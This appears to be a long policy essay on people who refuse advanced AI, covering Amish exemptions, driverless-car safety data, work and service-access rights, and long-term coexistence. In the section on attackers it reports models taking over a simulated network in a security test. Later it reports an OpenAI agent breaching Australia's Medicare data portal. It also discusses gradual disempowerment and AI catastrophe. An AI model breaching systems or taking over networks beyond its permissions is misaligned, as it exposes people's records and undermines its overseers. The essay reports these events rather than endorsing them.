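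The Social Security exemption also makes leaving costly. Amish workers who leave in middle age start paying the tax, but their exempt years don't count toward a pension, which generally requires ten years of taxed work. Congress could let people who leave pay the missing taxes in instalments. It would need to set a deadline, or people could stay exempt for decades and pay only when they were about to collect.

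An outside adviser could tell teenagers where they might live, how to get identity papers and how to return to school. This would take few staff. The 1968 survey that Douglas cited counted only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin, so one adviser could spend an hour with each of them in about seven weeks. Parents may suspect advisers of trying to win their children over to the outside world, and some parents would be right. Letting the church choose from several approved advisers would help, as would a rule that advisers answer questions and don't recommend leaving.

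The conversation also has to be private. In an Amish settlement, a walk around a field might be enough. In a community whose AI system reads every message and watches every meeting, the parents would have to agree in advance to switch it off for an hour, and the child would need some way to know it was off.

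## When refusing advanced AI endangers other people

Refusing AI creates a shared risk only when the AI would have made the person refusing it less dangerous to others. A farmer who drives his own truck creates such a risk if an AI would drive it more safely, but his refusal to use a chatbot endangers nobody. Some of these risks already exist in an early form, while others depend on technology that nobody has built.

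| What someone refuses | Status in December 2026 | How the danger adds up | Whether separation contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | In service in several American cities | Roughly as a total | Yes, on separate roads |
| AI that defends computers | In use | Often as a weakest link | Mostly, if the computers stay offline |
| AI-designed vaccines | Mostly a projection | Like measles vaccination | Partly |
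| Automated outbreak monitoring | Early projects | One good detector may be enough | Partly |
| Surveillance of everyone to prevent mass killing | A projection | As a weakest link | No |
| Compulsory moral enhancement | A projection | As a weakest link | No |

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 percent less common, which matters especially here because pedestrians haven't chosen either kind of car.

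Waymo raised its injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32 percent of such crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. But the institute's figure for San Francisco was only 35 percent, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), while Waymo's own figure for injury crashes there is 90 percent. The two studies may count different crashes, but a legislature still shouldn't base a law on the company's number alone.

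Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that few sober people would make. In November 2026, after repeated incidents at roadworks, California regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It had issued an earlier recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).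 Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries, but it was still working on a fix (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, so these failures don't contradict the 82 percent figure. The cars also travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Good evidence would therefore support a ban on human driving in central Phoenix, but very little would support one on the freeways outside the city.

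### The case for banning human drivers

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that selling driverless cars is unethical while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and that human driving should become illegal once the cars are safer for other people. Human drivers will then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots", they wrote. Their paper is an appendix to Monash University's *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018).

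Waymo's figures support comparing human driving to drunk driving. A driver at the usual American alcohol limit is roughly three or four times as likely to crash as a sober one. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have injury crashes at 5.6 times the rate of its cars.

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law against human driving. If someone turns off a car's automatic driving and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue, arguing that it was negligent for a person to drive at all. But Sparrow and Howard doubt that any government could ban human driving overnight, since the average American car was more than 11 years old when they wrote. They think it more likely that governments will require all new cars to drive themselves, with no option for a person to take over.

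Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, would ban the sale of new human-driven cars for public roads if driverless cars were as easy to get, similar in cost, equally useful, and less dangerous to others. They model the argument on the case for compulsory vaccination, and point out that two of the main objections to that don't apply. A vaccine exposes people to a new kind of risk, however small, whereas a driverless car only reduces a risk they already face. The ban also wouldn't require anyone to put anything into their body, which is the best reason to think it would be easier to justify than compulsory vaccination.

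In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) would also remove human drivers from regular traffic, though they propose a compromise for people who love driving. They argue that people don't accept serious risks from others without some compensation. This is close to Hansson's rule about fair systems of risk-taking. Human driving satisfies that rule while everybody depends on human drivers, but may no longer satisfy it once nobody does.

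For most people, the conditions that Bhargava and Berkey set don't yet hold. Waymo sells rides in some cities, but a nurse in rural Ohio can't buy a car that will drive her to work while she sleeps.

#### Whether the last refusers matter most

Bhargava and Berkey cite an estimate that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 percent of cars, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. That is an average of 110 lives per percentage point up to 10 percent, and about 300 per point between 50 and 90. If this is right, a refuser does more harm as others adopt, because driverless cars can coordinate only with one another. With measles, by contrast, one more refuser matters less once immunity is well above the herd immunity threshold.

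Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt the estimate of 1,100 lives saved. Its cars are already much safer than human drivers, even though people drive nearly all the cars around them. If 10 percent of driving became 82 percent safer, deaths might fall by about 8 percent, but 1,100 is only about 3 percent of the 32,675 people who died on American roads in 2014. The danger from human drivers is probably closer to the sum of the risks each one adds than the estimate implies.

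Suppose the 100,000 people in the imaginary town each travel 10,000 miles a year by car, and Waymo's two injury-crash rates apply to all of them.

| Share who drive themselves | Injury crashes a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 670 |
| 5% | 825 |
| 20% | 1,290 |
| Everyone | 3,770 |

The 5,000 refusers add 155 crashes a year, or one per refuser every 32 years. (These figures count each car's crashes, so a collision between two cars may count twice.) The harm would be roughly proportional to the number of refusers, with no threshold at which refusal suddenly becomes dangerous, so the town could tolerate a few of them.

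### Replies from people who want to drive

A libertarian might compare a commuter who refuses a driverless car with someone who drives for fun. Driving for fun instead of staying at home adds 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Driving to work instead of riding in a driverless car adds only 3.10, because the driverless car would have caused some crashes too. If driving for fun isn't wrong today, it is hard to see why the commuter's choice would be.

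This is a good argument against treating each human driver as a criminal, but it is less persuasive against regulation, because speed limits also forbid many trips that would have ended safely. Bhargava and Berkey would probably say that pleasure doesn't justify the Sunday drive either, since they deny that it justifies driving a Hummer where a smaller car would do.

Other defenders of driving appeal to freedom. The former German constitutional judge Udo di Fabio thinks people should be able to decide whether to give up the steering wheel, according to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020). The Texas Public Policy Foundation describes a bill that would have put a right to human driving into the state's constitution. UnHerd (2019) reported that the Human Driving Association, which wants a similar amendment to the US Constitution, had 10,000 members,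 although nobody was yet threatening to stop them from driving. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* accepts that such a right exists but limits it to non-public roads, because of the harm human driving does to others.

The Dakota Digital Academy replies that requiring people to use driverless cars needs much stronger justification than allowing them to. That is reasonable, and Waymo's difficulties on freeways show why a legislature should wait for evidence about each type of road before requiring driverless cars there.

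Drivers also differ widely in how safely they drive. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small group of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a driverless car can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. They expect engineers to make driverless cars safer than most drivers quickly. Until then, a blanket ban on human driving would stop a careful 55-year-old from driving in order to stop a reckless 19-year-old, whom a stricter licence test might stop just as well.

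### Terms for human drivers

Insurance is the simplest condition to impose because it charges refusers for the danger they create without forbidding anything. At an illustrative $50,000 per injury crash, each refuser in the imaginary town would owe about $1,550 a year for the extra 0.031 crashes. Insurers can charge careful drivers less, which is fairer than a flat fee. But many American states require as little as $25,000 of cover for one injured person, so a refuser could disable somebody for life with insurance that pays for only a few weeks in hospital. A government that lets people keep driving should raise that minimum. It should also help drivers who can't yet afford a driverless ride, since they haven't refused the technology. Bhargava and Berkey suggest tax credits and a scheme to buy back old cars.

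Lower speeds reduce the harm. A car at 20 miles an hour has 56 percent less energy in a collision than the same car at 30. A ten-mile trip would take 30 minutes instead of 20, but that is a much smaller burden than losing the right to drive. Slow human drivers would also hold up everyone behind them, so a town might confine them to certain streets at rush hour.

Separate roads would protect other people best. Building them for a small minority would cost too much, but a city could reserve its centre for driverless cars and leave rural roads open to everyone. The restriction would then apply where there are the most pedestrians and driverless taxis are easiest to find.

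Horse-drawn buggies can't be automated, so any ban on human driving would also need an exception for them, and presumably for bicycles. The Amish might otherwise find the change easier than most drivers would, because many of their churches already let members ride in cars they don't own. However, a bishop might see a driverless taxi differently from a neighbour's van.

### Computers that attackers can borrow

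Attackers can use one person's poorly defended computer to harm strangers. In October 2016, attackers used perhaps 100,000 hijacked cameras, routers and video recorders to attack one internet company, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. Most of the devices' owners probably never knew. In 2013, thieves used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into the American retailer Target's network and take the details of about 40 million payment cards.

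AI makes such break-ins easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show that the models could take over every real company's network. But if criminals get similar models, a business that refuses to use AI to find and fix its security weaknesses may become the easiest way into its partners' systems.

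Suppose 50 businesses have access to a hospital's network, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of letting an attacker through. The hospital's yearly risk is about 5 percent. If one business refuses AI defences and its own chance rises to 20 percent, the hospital's risk rises to about 24 percent. The other 49 can do little about it, because the attacker needs only one way in. (The hospital can limit what each business can reach, and it should do that anyway.)

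Disconnection is the natural substitute duty. A dentist who objects to AI can keep patients' records on paper, or on a computer that never goes online. That removes nearly all of the danger to others without violating the dentist's convictions. The hospital can easily check compliance because it can see who has access to its network. An offline office would still have to be careful about what it plugs in. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick.

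Staying offline will become harder as banks and government offices close their counters. A county that asks refusers to disconnect should keep a counter open for them, because otherwise they would have to act against their convictions to collect their pensions.

A water company has a much weaker claim to refuse than a dentist. Its customers can't switch to another supplier, and they suffer if an attacker shuts off the pumps. If its managers object to AI defences, they should have to show that staff can run the pumps by hand with the control system offline. Companies that build models capable of these attacks are also partly to blame, so refusers shouldn't be held responsible for every new danger those models create.

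### Vaccines and outbreak monitoring

In 2022, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built around a protein particle that researchers had designed on a computer. Vaccines that an AI system designs mostly by itself are still a projection, but it is easy to imagine someone refusing one.

Objectors might distrust what the vaccine does or where it came from. An objection to its origin resembles the Perrys' concern about fetal cells, and the best response to both is to offer another vaccine if one exists. If AI designed the only vaccine that works, the danger to others depends on how contagious the disease is. To stop the spread of a disease with an R0 of 3, two-thirds of people must be immune, so a vaccine that works in 90 percent of people has to reach 74 percent of them. About a quarter of the population could refuse if the refusers were spread evenly, but hardly anyone could if the disease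 were as contagious as measles.

AI might produce a vaccine within days of an outbreak, before anyone has watched its effects for long. Someone who wants to wait three months before taking it has a better case than someone who refuses a measles vaccine with decades of safety records. During those months, the person could reasonably be asked to stay away from crowds and nursing homes, and the government could pay for lost wages, as in the quarantine agreement for measles.

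Outbreak monitoring requires less from people. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American project, checks the genetic material in sewage for sequences that are becoming more common, which could reveal a new disease before doctors recognise it. Nobody has to give a name or a sample. A town could refuse to take part, though it would be hard for a single household to do so.

One town's refusal of disease monitoring does little harm if an infection starts elsewhere and spreads widely, because any other town on its path may detect it. Refusal is more dangerous when the outbreak begins in the refusing town. If cases double every four days, a two-week delay in detection means about 11 times as many infections by the time somebody notices. Many Amish homes aren't on a public sewer, so sewage monitoring would miss them even if they didn't object to it.

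A refusing town could offer another way to detect outbreaks. Its doctor could send a state laboratory samples, without names, from patients with unexplained fevers, or the county could test sewage at the hospital the town's patients use. Either would find an outbreak later than sampling inside the town, but much earlier than waiting for deaths.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a case in which even a few refusers might be too many. He compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon by running a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have banned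 glass, and some people would have used the weapon.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no effective way to solve its largest problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He doesn't claim to know that this is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

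One remedy he considers is monitoring everybody. In his "high-tech panopticon", each person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers when somebody seems to be building a weapon.

Exemptions are hard to fit into such a system. Suppose one person in ten million would attempt an attack each year, which means 800 attempts among 8 billion unwatched people. Surveillance that covered 99 percent of people and stopped every attempt among them would still leave 8 attempts a year. If it exempted only about 421,200 people, the number of Amish in North America, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 4 percent a year and 34 percent over ten years. Even a sincere and peaceful community would therefore be asking others to accept a serious risk, because nobody can promise that it will never contain one person who wants to kill everyone.

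#### Objections from liberty and power

The system's false alarms would harm many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would send officers to 8 million innocent people to find fewer than 800 attackers, so roughly 1 in 10,000 of the people it flagged would be guilty. People it never flagged would still have to wear a camera around their neck, including in the bedroom and at confession.

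The people who control the cameras may also be more dangerous than the people being watched. A government that can see every meeting can break up every opposition party. If the chance of a tyrant taking over the system were 1 percent a year, the chance over 50 years would be about 40 percent. Nobody could then organise in secret to remove him. Bostrom warns that building the machinery for total control is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

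His argument also depends on a black ball that only total surveillance could stop. Many dangerous technologies need something unusual, such as enriched uranium or made-to-order DNA, so a government can watch the sellers instead of the whole population. A community could then agree to give up laboratory equipment and let inspectors check its purchases, in exchange for not being filmed. An Amish settlement would give up very little under this agreement. The agreement fails only if a weapon needs nothing more than glass, metal and a battery, and nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible. Until someone does, the hypothesis is a strong reason to control dangerous materials but only a weak reason to film everyone who refuses the technology.

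### Compulsory moral enhancement

Bostrom's dangerous world would also become safer if nobody wanted to destroy it. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it is much easier to do harm than good, since one person with a weapon can kill many more people than one person can usually save. Science keeps increasing the power of the malicious few, so Persson and Savulescu wanted research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or other treatments that would make people more altruistic and fair. They thought any safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer.

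In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the philosopher John Harris replied that goodness requires the freedom to do wrong. He argued that someone who can't choose evil deserves no credit for avoiding it, and that something important would be lost if everyone became like that. Savulescu and Persson answered that people who are already kind find cruelty almost unthinkable, yet nobody calls them unfree.

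That answer works for a person who chooses the treatment, but less well for one who doesn't. A vaccine changes how the body responds to a virus, while moral enhancement would change what a person cares about, perhaps including the convictions behind the refusal. A devout objector might no longer object after treatment. Whoever chose the treatment would also have to decide what counts as moral, using their own unenhanced judgment.

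The treatment would also have to work on nearly everyone. With the figures used for surveillance, a drug that removed the wish to kill from 99 percent of people would still leave 8 attempts a year. A government would intrude on the minds of billions of people and still need to control dangerous materials. If it developed a safe treatment, it could limit the requirement to people who work with deadly pathogens, who could refuse and take another job. No such treatment exists, so refusing one does not currently endanger anyone.

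### Refusers as a reserve

Refusers might also make their neighbours safer by keeping human drivers available when automated ones fail. Sparrow and Howard expect people to lose the skill of driving as they practise less, and they note that all cars with the same software effectively have the same driver. A bad update could therefore affect every car in a fleet at once, which is why Waymo had to recall its entire fleet. When Waymo paused its freeway rides, its customers could still find a human to drive them, which they couldn't have done in a country without human drivers.

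In 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars, about ten years after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

The need for a reserve doesn't justify unlimited refusal. In the imaginary town, 5,000 human drivers add 155 injury crashes a year, or 7,750 over fifty years. If driverless cars failed for one week in that time, the drivers would have to prevent as much harm in that week as those 7,750 crashes caused. But 200 drivers would be enough to run the ambulances and food trucks, and they would add about 6 crashes a year, or fewer if they practised on a closed track. Every additional driver adds danger, but the benefit of keeping a skill alive depends mainly on having enough people who are good at it.

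Refusers are natural volunteers because they would practise anyway, but that doesn't guarantee they would be useful. An Amish family may farm with horses, but many Amish businesses depend on customers and suppliers who use computers, and the Amish could feed only a tiny share of the continent. A human driver can't help if the fuel pumps need an AI system to authorise payment. A town that wants a reserve has to test it, perhaps by switching off automatic systems in one district for a day to see whether food and medicine still arrive.

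The town could make this service a substitute duty. Refusers who wanted to keep driving would pass a yearly test, keep their vehicles ready and respond in emergencies, and in return the town would pay part of their higher insurance. It could offer similar support for a paper-based clinic or a hand-operated water pump. The payment should depend on passing the test, since a reserve that has never practised might fail when the AI does.

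## How people who refuse advanced AI could be protected for the long term

Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, writes and reviews her code by hand. "Just two years ago, how else would you do it?" she told Business Insider. In April 2026 Maus, a Unitarian Universalist, asked the large tech-entertainment company where she works to excuse her from using AI, citing environmental and ethical concerns. The company agreed in May, according to Gizmodo's *The Pope's AI warning could help workers seek religious exemptions from using AI*.

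In September the University of Kentucky gave a similar exemption to David Durman, a research administrator who edits grant applications. Durman, a humanist, says in a statement reproduced in *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) that his beliefs require him to take personal responsibility for the morality of his actions. Nobody had ordered him to use AI, but he told Osmonbekov (2026) for *As bosses push workers to use AI* that he wanted an exemption in place before anyone did.

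Durman's exemption is narrow. According to Mollman's *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (2026), the university may still expect him to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that use it. The university may also review the arrangement as his job and the technology change. Narrow requests are easier to grant, so Law360's *Handling religious objections to AI use* advises employers to ask whether an objector wants to limit only their own use or other people's too.

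Both employers agreed without a court ruling, so neither case sets a precedent, as Nugent points out. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires American employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs, and comparable moral ones, unless this would cause undue hardship. Since *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), undue hardship has meant substantial extra costs for the particular business. Political and economic objections don't count, so an engineer who refuses AI only because it may put colleagues out of work has no claim.

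More requests are coming. Devjani Mishra, a lawyer who represents employers, said in *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI Faith Friction At Work* (2026) that her clients' employees were already asking "to somehow carve their work away from AI". But the better AI gets, the harder these exemptions will be to keep. Suppose an engineer on $150,000 a year does one unit of work by hand, and colleagues on the same pay do more with AI:

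| Colleague's output with AI | Employer's cost per unit | Yearly cost of exempting the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 units | $125,000 | $25,000 |
| 3 units | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 units | $15,000 | $135,000 |

The last column is what the employer would pay colleagues to do the work the engineer doesn't get done, not counting the price of the AI. A large company might have to absorb $25,000, but $135,000 is nearly the engineer's whole salary. An employer may not even need to prove hardship. In HR Brew's *After Pope Leo XVI weighed in on AI, employers may see religious accommodation requests*, a lawyer named Segal says that accommodating an objector "doesn't mean accepting lower productivity standards". If employers come to base those standards on work done with AI, Maus could lose her job even with her exemption.

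### A right to deal with a person

People who refuse advanced AI still have to bank, see doctors and collect pensions. From 1 January 2027, Californians will be able to demand a human customer service agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must try in good faith to connect the customer within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in*. In December 2025, Spain passed a law that lets customers of large firms ask for a person. Nearly four years earlier, Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired doctor, had started a petition about his bank that more than 600,000 people signed, according to Prajapati's *The EU is digital by default, but human by right* (2026).

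Those laws cover companies. For government services, the Swiss canton of Geneva has had a constitutional "right to an offline life" since 2023, and Neuchâtel's voters approved one in 2024. Both votes passed with over 90 percent, and the right prevents state services from ever becoming entirely digital, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein promises access to its agencies and courts in person and in writing, and forbids disadvantaging anyone for the method they choose, according to EDRi's *German petition calls for a fundamental right to 'a life without digital coercion'*. Refusers need the ban on disadvantaging people as well as the promise of access, because an agency could keep its counter open but make the people who use it wait six months.

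An official at a counter may still enter a refuser's form into an AI system. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law partly addresses this by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the human must really consider the case. But an official who weighs an AI system's recommendation and agrees with it has met that requirement, so the article gives refusers a human decision without keeping AI out of it. A legislature can also repeal a right that exists only in ordinary law. Britain dropped its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now permits most such automated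 decisions, subject to safeguards.

For now, refusers have many allies. Prajapati reports that 40 percent of Europeans lack basic digital skills, and a trade union sponsored the California bill. Zurich's government warns that running services both online and offline is expensive, but closing the counters would anger many pensioners. This support could disappear if AI systems become so easy to talk to that nobody needs digital skills. Refusers would then be almost the only people still using the counters. They might be left with rules like Denmark's, which exempt people who can't manage its digital services but may not help a capable person who won't use them.

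### What other people's AI can do to refusers

Access to a service counter doesn't protect the income of someone who refuses AI. AI might make manufactured tables so cheap that an Amish furniture maker loses most of his customers. Some people will pay extra for handmade furniture, and he would benefit from cheaper goods himself. But AI can't increase the supply of land in Lancaster County, so he may still struggle to afford it.

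The owner of an 80-acre farm worth $20,000 an acre would pay $16,000 a year under a 1 percent property tax. If data centres and automated factories bid the price up to $100,000 an acre, the tax would rise to $80,000. An owner who earns $40,000 a year from the farm would then owe twice his income and have to sell. Pennsylvania already lets farmers avoid this by paying tax on what their land is worth as farmland, but a young couple looking for their first farm would still face the full price.

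AI can also reach people who refuse to use it. A scammer could call a family's landline with a clone of their bishop's voice and ask for money. The cheap, prolonged manipulation that Shlegeris imagines would also work by letter. In 2024, American regulators ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices, so callers need the recipient's consent to use them, but this is unlikely to deter fraudsters abroad.

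AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also reach refusers' records. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Medicare covers Australians who have never used a chatbot, and they can't avoid this danger by disconnecting their own computers. They need developers to report such breaches within days. They also need developers to pay for the damage even if no one was careless, as German farmers must when their GM crops spread.

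### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose less by neglecting human interests.

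Competition can bring this about without anyone choosing it, and makes it hard to stop. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that holds back fears its rivals. Losses in one area also weaken people in the others. For example, companies that earn their money from AI can pay for lobbying and media, which shape what voters want and what the law allows.

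If AI took outsiders' jobs, an Amish church would still need its own farmers, midwives and carpenters, so its members would remain useful to one another. But the church would have even less influence over outsiders than it has now. Public outcry over the IRS's seizure of Valentine Byler's horses helped the Amish win their Social Security exemption because politicians cared what voters thought. If voters no longer matter much to politicians, public sympathy won't protect a minority.

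The argument describes a mechanism but doesn't show how fast or how far it would go. Pensioners are a good counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democracies treat them well because they vote. People might also own the AI systems and use them to watch their governments. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a faithful AI system can still do harm by helping the institution it serves to outcompete others. Pensioners also have working children who vote and whom governments still need. The example gives some reason to hope that votes can protect people who produce little, but no country has tested this with almost everyone in that position.

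### Nobody can opt out of a catastrophe

Refusing advanced AI would not protect the Amish if the technology killed everyone, so some people want limits that bind everybody. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the campaign group Pause AI. Another endorser, the Future of Life Institute, organised a more specific statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

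Many people who want such limits presumably use AI every day, so they aren't refusers. Their complaint is that other people are putting their lives at risk, and even a devoted user of AI can make it. Refusers have a slightly stronger complaint, because Hansson's rule requires that people exposed to a risk benefit in return, and someone who will decline the cures benefits less. Nobody can apply Nozick's compensation principle if the people owed compensation have all died.

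The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down are "a form of murder". Amodei takes AI's dangers much more seriously, but he also thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If he is right, a veto by people who don't want the resulting treatments would deny them to people who do.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay costs 6 million lives. There are about 8 billion people, so the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than:

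6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

The required reduction in risk is small, and it would be even smaller if we counted future generations. But developers have to use the year to make AI safer. If they merely start the same dangerous project twelve months later, the delay will have led to 6 million deaths without reducing the risk.

This supports a safety limit much better than it supports a veto for refusers. Everyone, including refusers, should have a vote on how much risk developers may take, and developers should have to show that they are below the limit. A person who still objects once the danger is very low is objecting to AI itself, and others may fairly answer that they want the medicine AI could provide. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a future in which the whole world returns to an Amish-like way of life to prevent superintelligence. The Amish ask adults to choose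 that life, but this future would impose it on everyone.

### Three designs for living apart

If the world avoids catastrophe, refusers will need somewhere to live. Nozick ends *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a "framework for utopia." He imagines that anyone can create a world just by thinking of it, and that everyone in that world can leave to create their own. A stable world, one that nobody wants to leave, can't exploit its members, because they could get better terms elsewhere. Nozick thought that in real life this would mean many communities, each with its own rules, under a minimal state that only prevents violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He accepted that real communities get in each other's way and that children would have to learn about the alternatives.

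Competition for members protects people whom other communities want, because they can threaten to leave if they are treated badly. In an economy run by AI, a farmer who refuses to use it may get no offers, so that threat won't help him. He would be safest in a community that values him for reasons other than what he produces, as a church generally does.

Alexander (2014), a psychiatrist and blogger, proposed something similar in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. In this thought experiment, a wizard reveals a huge uninhabited archipelago, and anyone with an idea for a society can found it on an island. A central government, UniGov, forbids war, deals with harm that crosses between islands and makes sure people can leave. It also restricts unwanted culture, such as television broadcast to an island that has chosen to live without it. Of the three designs, only this one directly addresses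 manipulation. However, it assumes a supply of free land, which is the refusers' scarcest resource.

In the "libertarian utopia" that Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0*, some land belongs to machines, some is mixed, and some is for humans only. The human-only zones ban machines as intelligent as people, and their residents live much as people do today but are richer. Property rights protect these zones, so they last only as long as the machines, which could easily take the land, continue to respect those rights.

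| | Who defends the borders | Who judges disputes | Must refusers rely on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | A minimal state | The state's courts | Yes, if its police and army do |
| Alexander | UniGov | UniGov | Yes, once other islands have powerful AI |
| Tegmark | Whoever enforces property rights | Courts that machines accept | Yes |

It is hard to see how any design could avoid the reliance on AI shown in the last column. Rifles won't stop a swarm of drones, and a community without AI can't tell whether someone is tampering with its water supply remotely. Relying on AI needn't violate the refusers' beliefs. The Amish already live under the protection of an army they won't join, and many accept rides in cars they won't own. They might accept an AI-equipped guard on the same terms, or a lawyer who uses AI to argue their case against a company with extensive AI of its own.

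Relying on a guard leaves refusers at the guard's mercy. India's navy and police could easily overrun North Sentinel Island, and the islanders are safe because India chooses to protect them. Refusers would be safer if several governments protected them, so that one could object when another misbehaved. They should also have access to a court that their guards don't control. Nozick and Alexander both make a single government the guard and the judge, which is a serious weakness when the complaint is about the guard.

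### When refusers multiply

A community of 400,000 that doubles every 20 years would have 12.8 million members after a century (400,000 × 2⁵). The Amish have grown almost as fast. They numbered 421,200 in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. At that rate, their population doubles every 22 or 23 years and would reach about 9 million in 2126.

The future Amish population depends on how many children stay Amish and on birth rates, which nobody can forecast a century ahead. Families may shrink as fewer Amish farm. The next table assumes five children per couple and 25 years per generation. It also assumes an 80-acre farm for every household of eight, although many Amish no longer farm, and compares the total land needed with the roughly 880 million acres of American farmland.

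| Share of children who stay | Population after a century | Land needed | Share of American farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Today) | 421,200 | 4 million acres | 0.5% |
| 60% | 2.1 million | 21 million acres | 2.4% |
| 85% | 8.6 million | 86 million acres | 10% |
| 99% | 15.8 million | 158 million acres | 18% |

A government could set aside half a percent of its farmland for refusers without much complaint, but it couldn't do the same with 18 percent. If it fixes the boundary today, the reserve will be too small for the refusers' great-grandchildren. If it promises to enlarge the reserve as their population grows, they can take more land from adopters by having large families. It is fairer to let refusers buy land on the open market, as the Amish do now, provided they have some money to compete with AI companies for it. A fixed reserve makes more sense as a minimum that nobody can buy or tax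 away from them.

Votes should stay equal, but population growth could turn refusers into a majority, and adopters would then need protection. The Lancaster settlement has more than 40,000 Amish in a county of about 560,000. If it kept doubling every 22 or 23 years and the rest of the county's population stayed level, the Amish would outnumber everyone else there in a little over 80 years. They have mostly stayed out of politics, but a majority could ban driverless cars or AI clinics across the county. Both sides therefore have a reason to write rules now that protect whichever becomes the minority, including rights both to use a technology and to refuse it.

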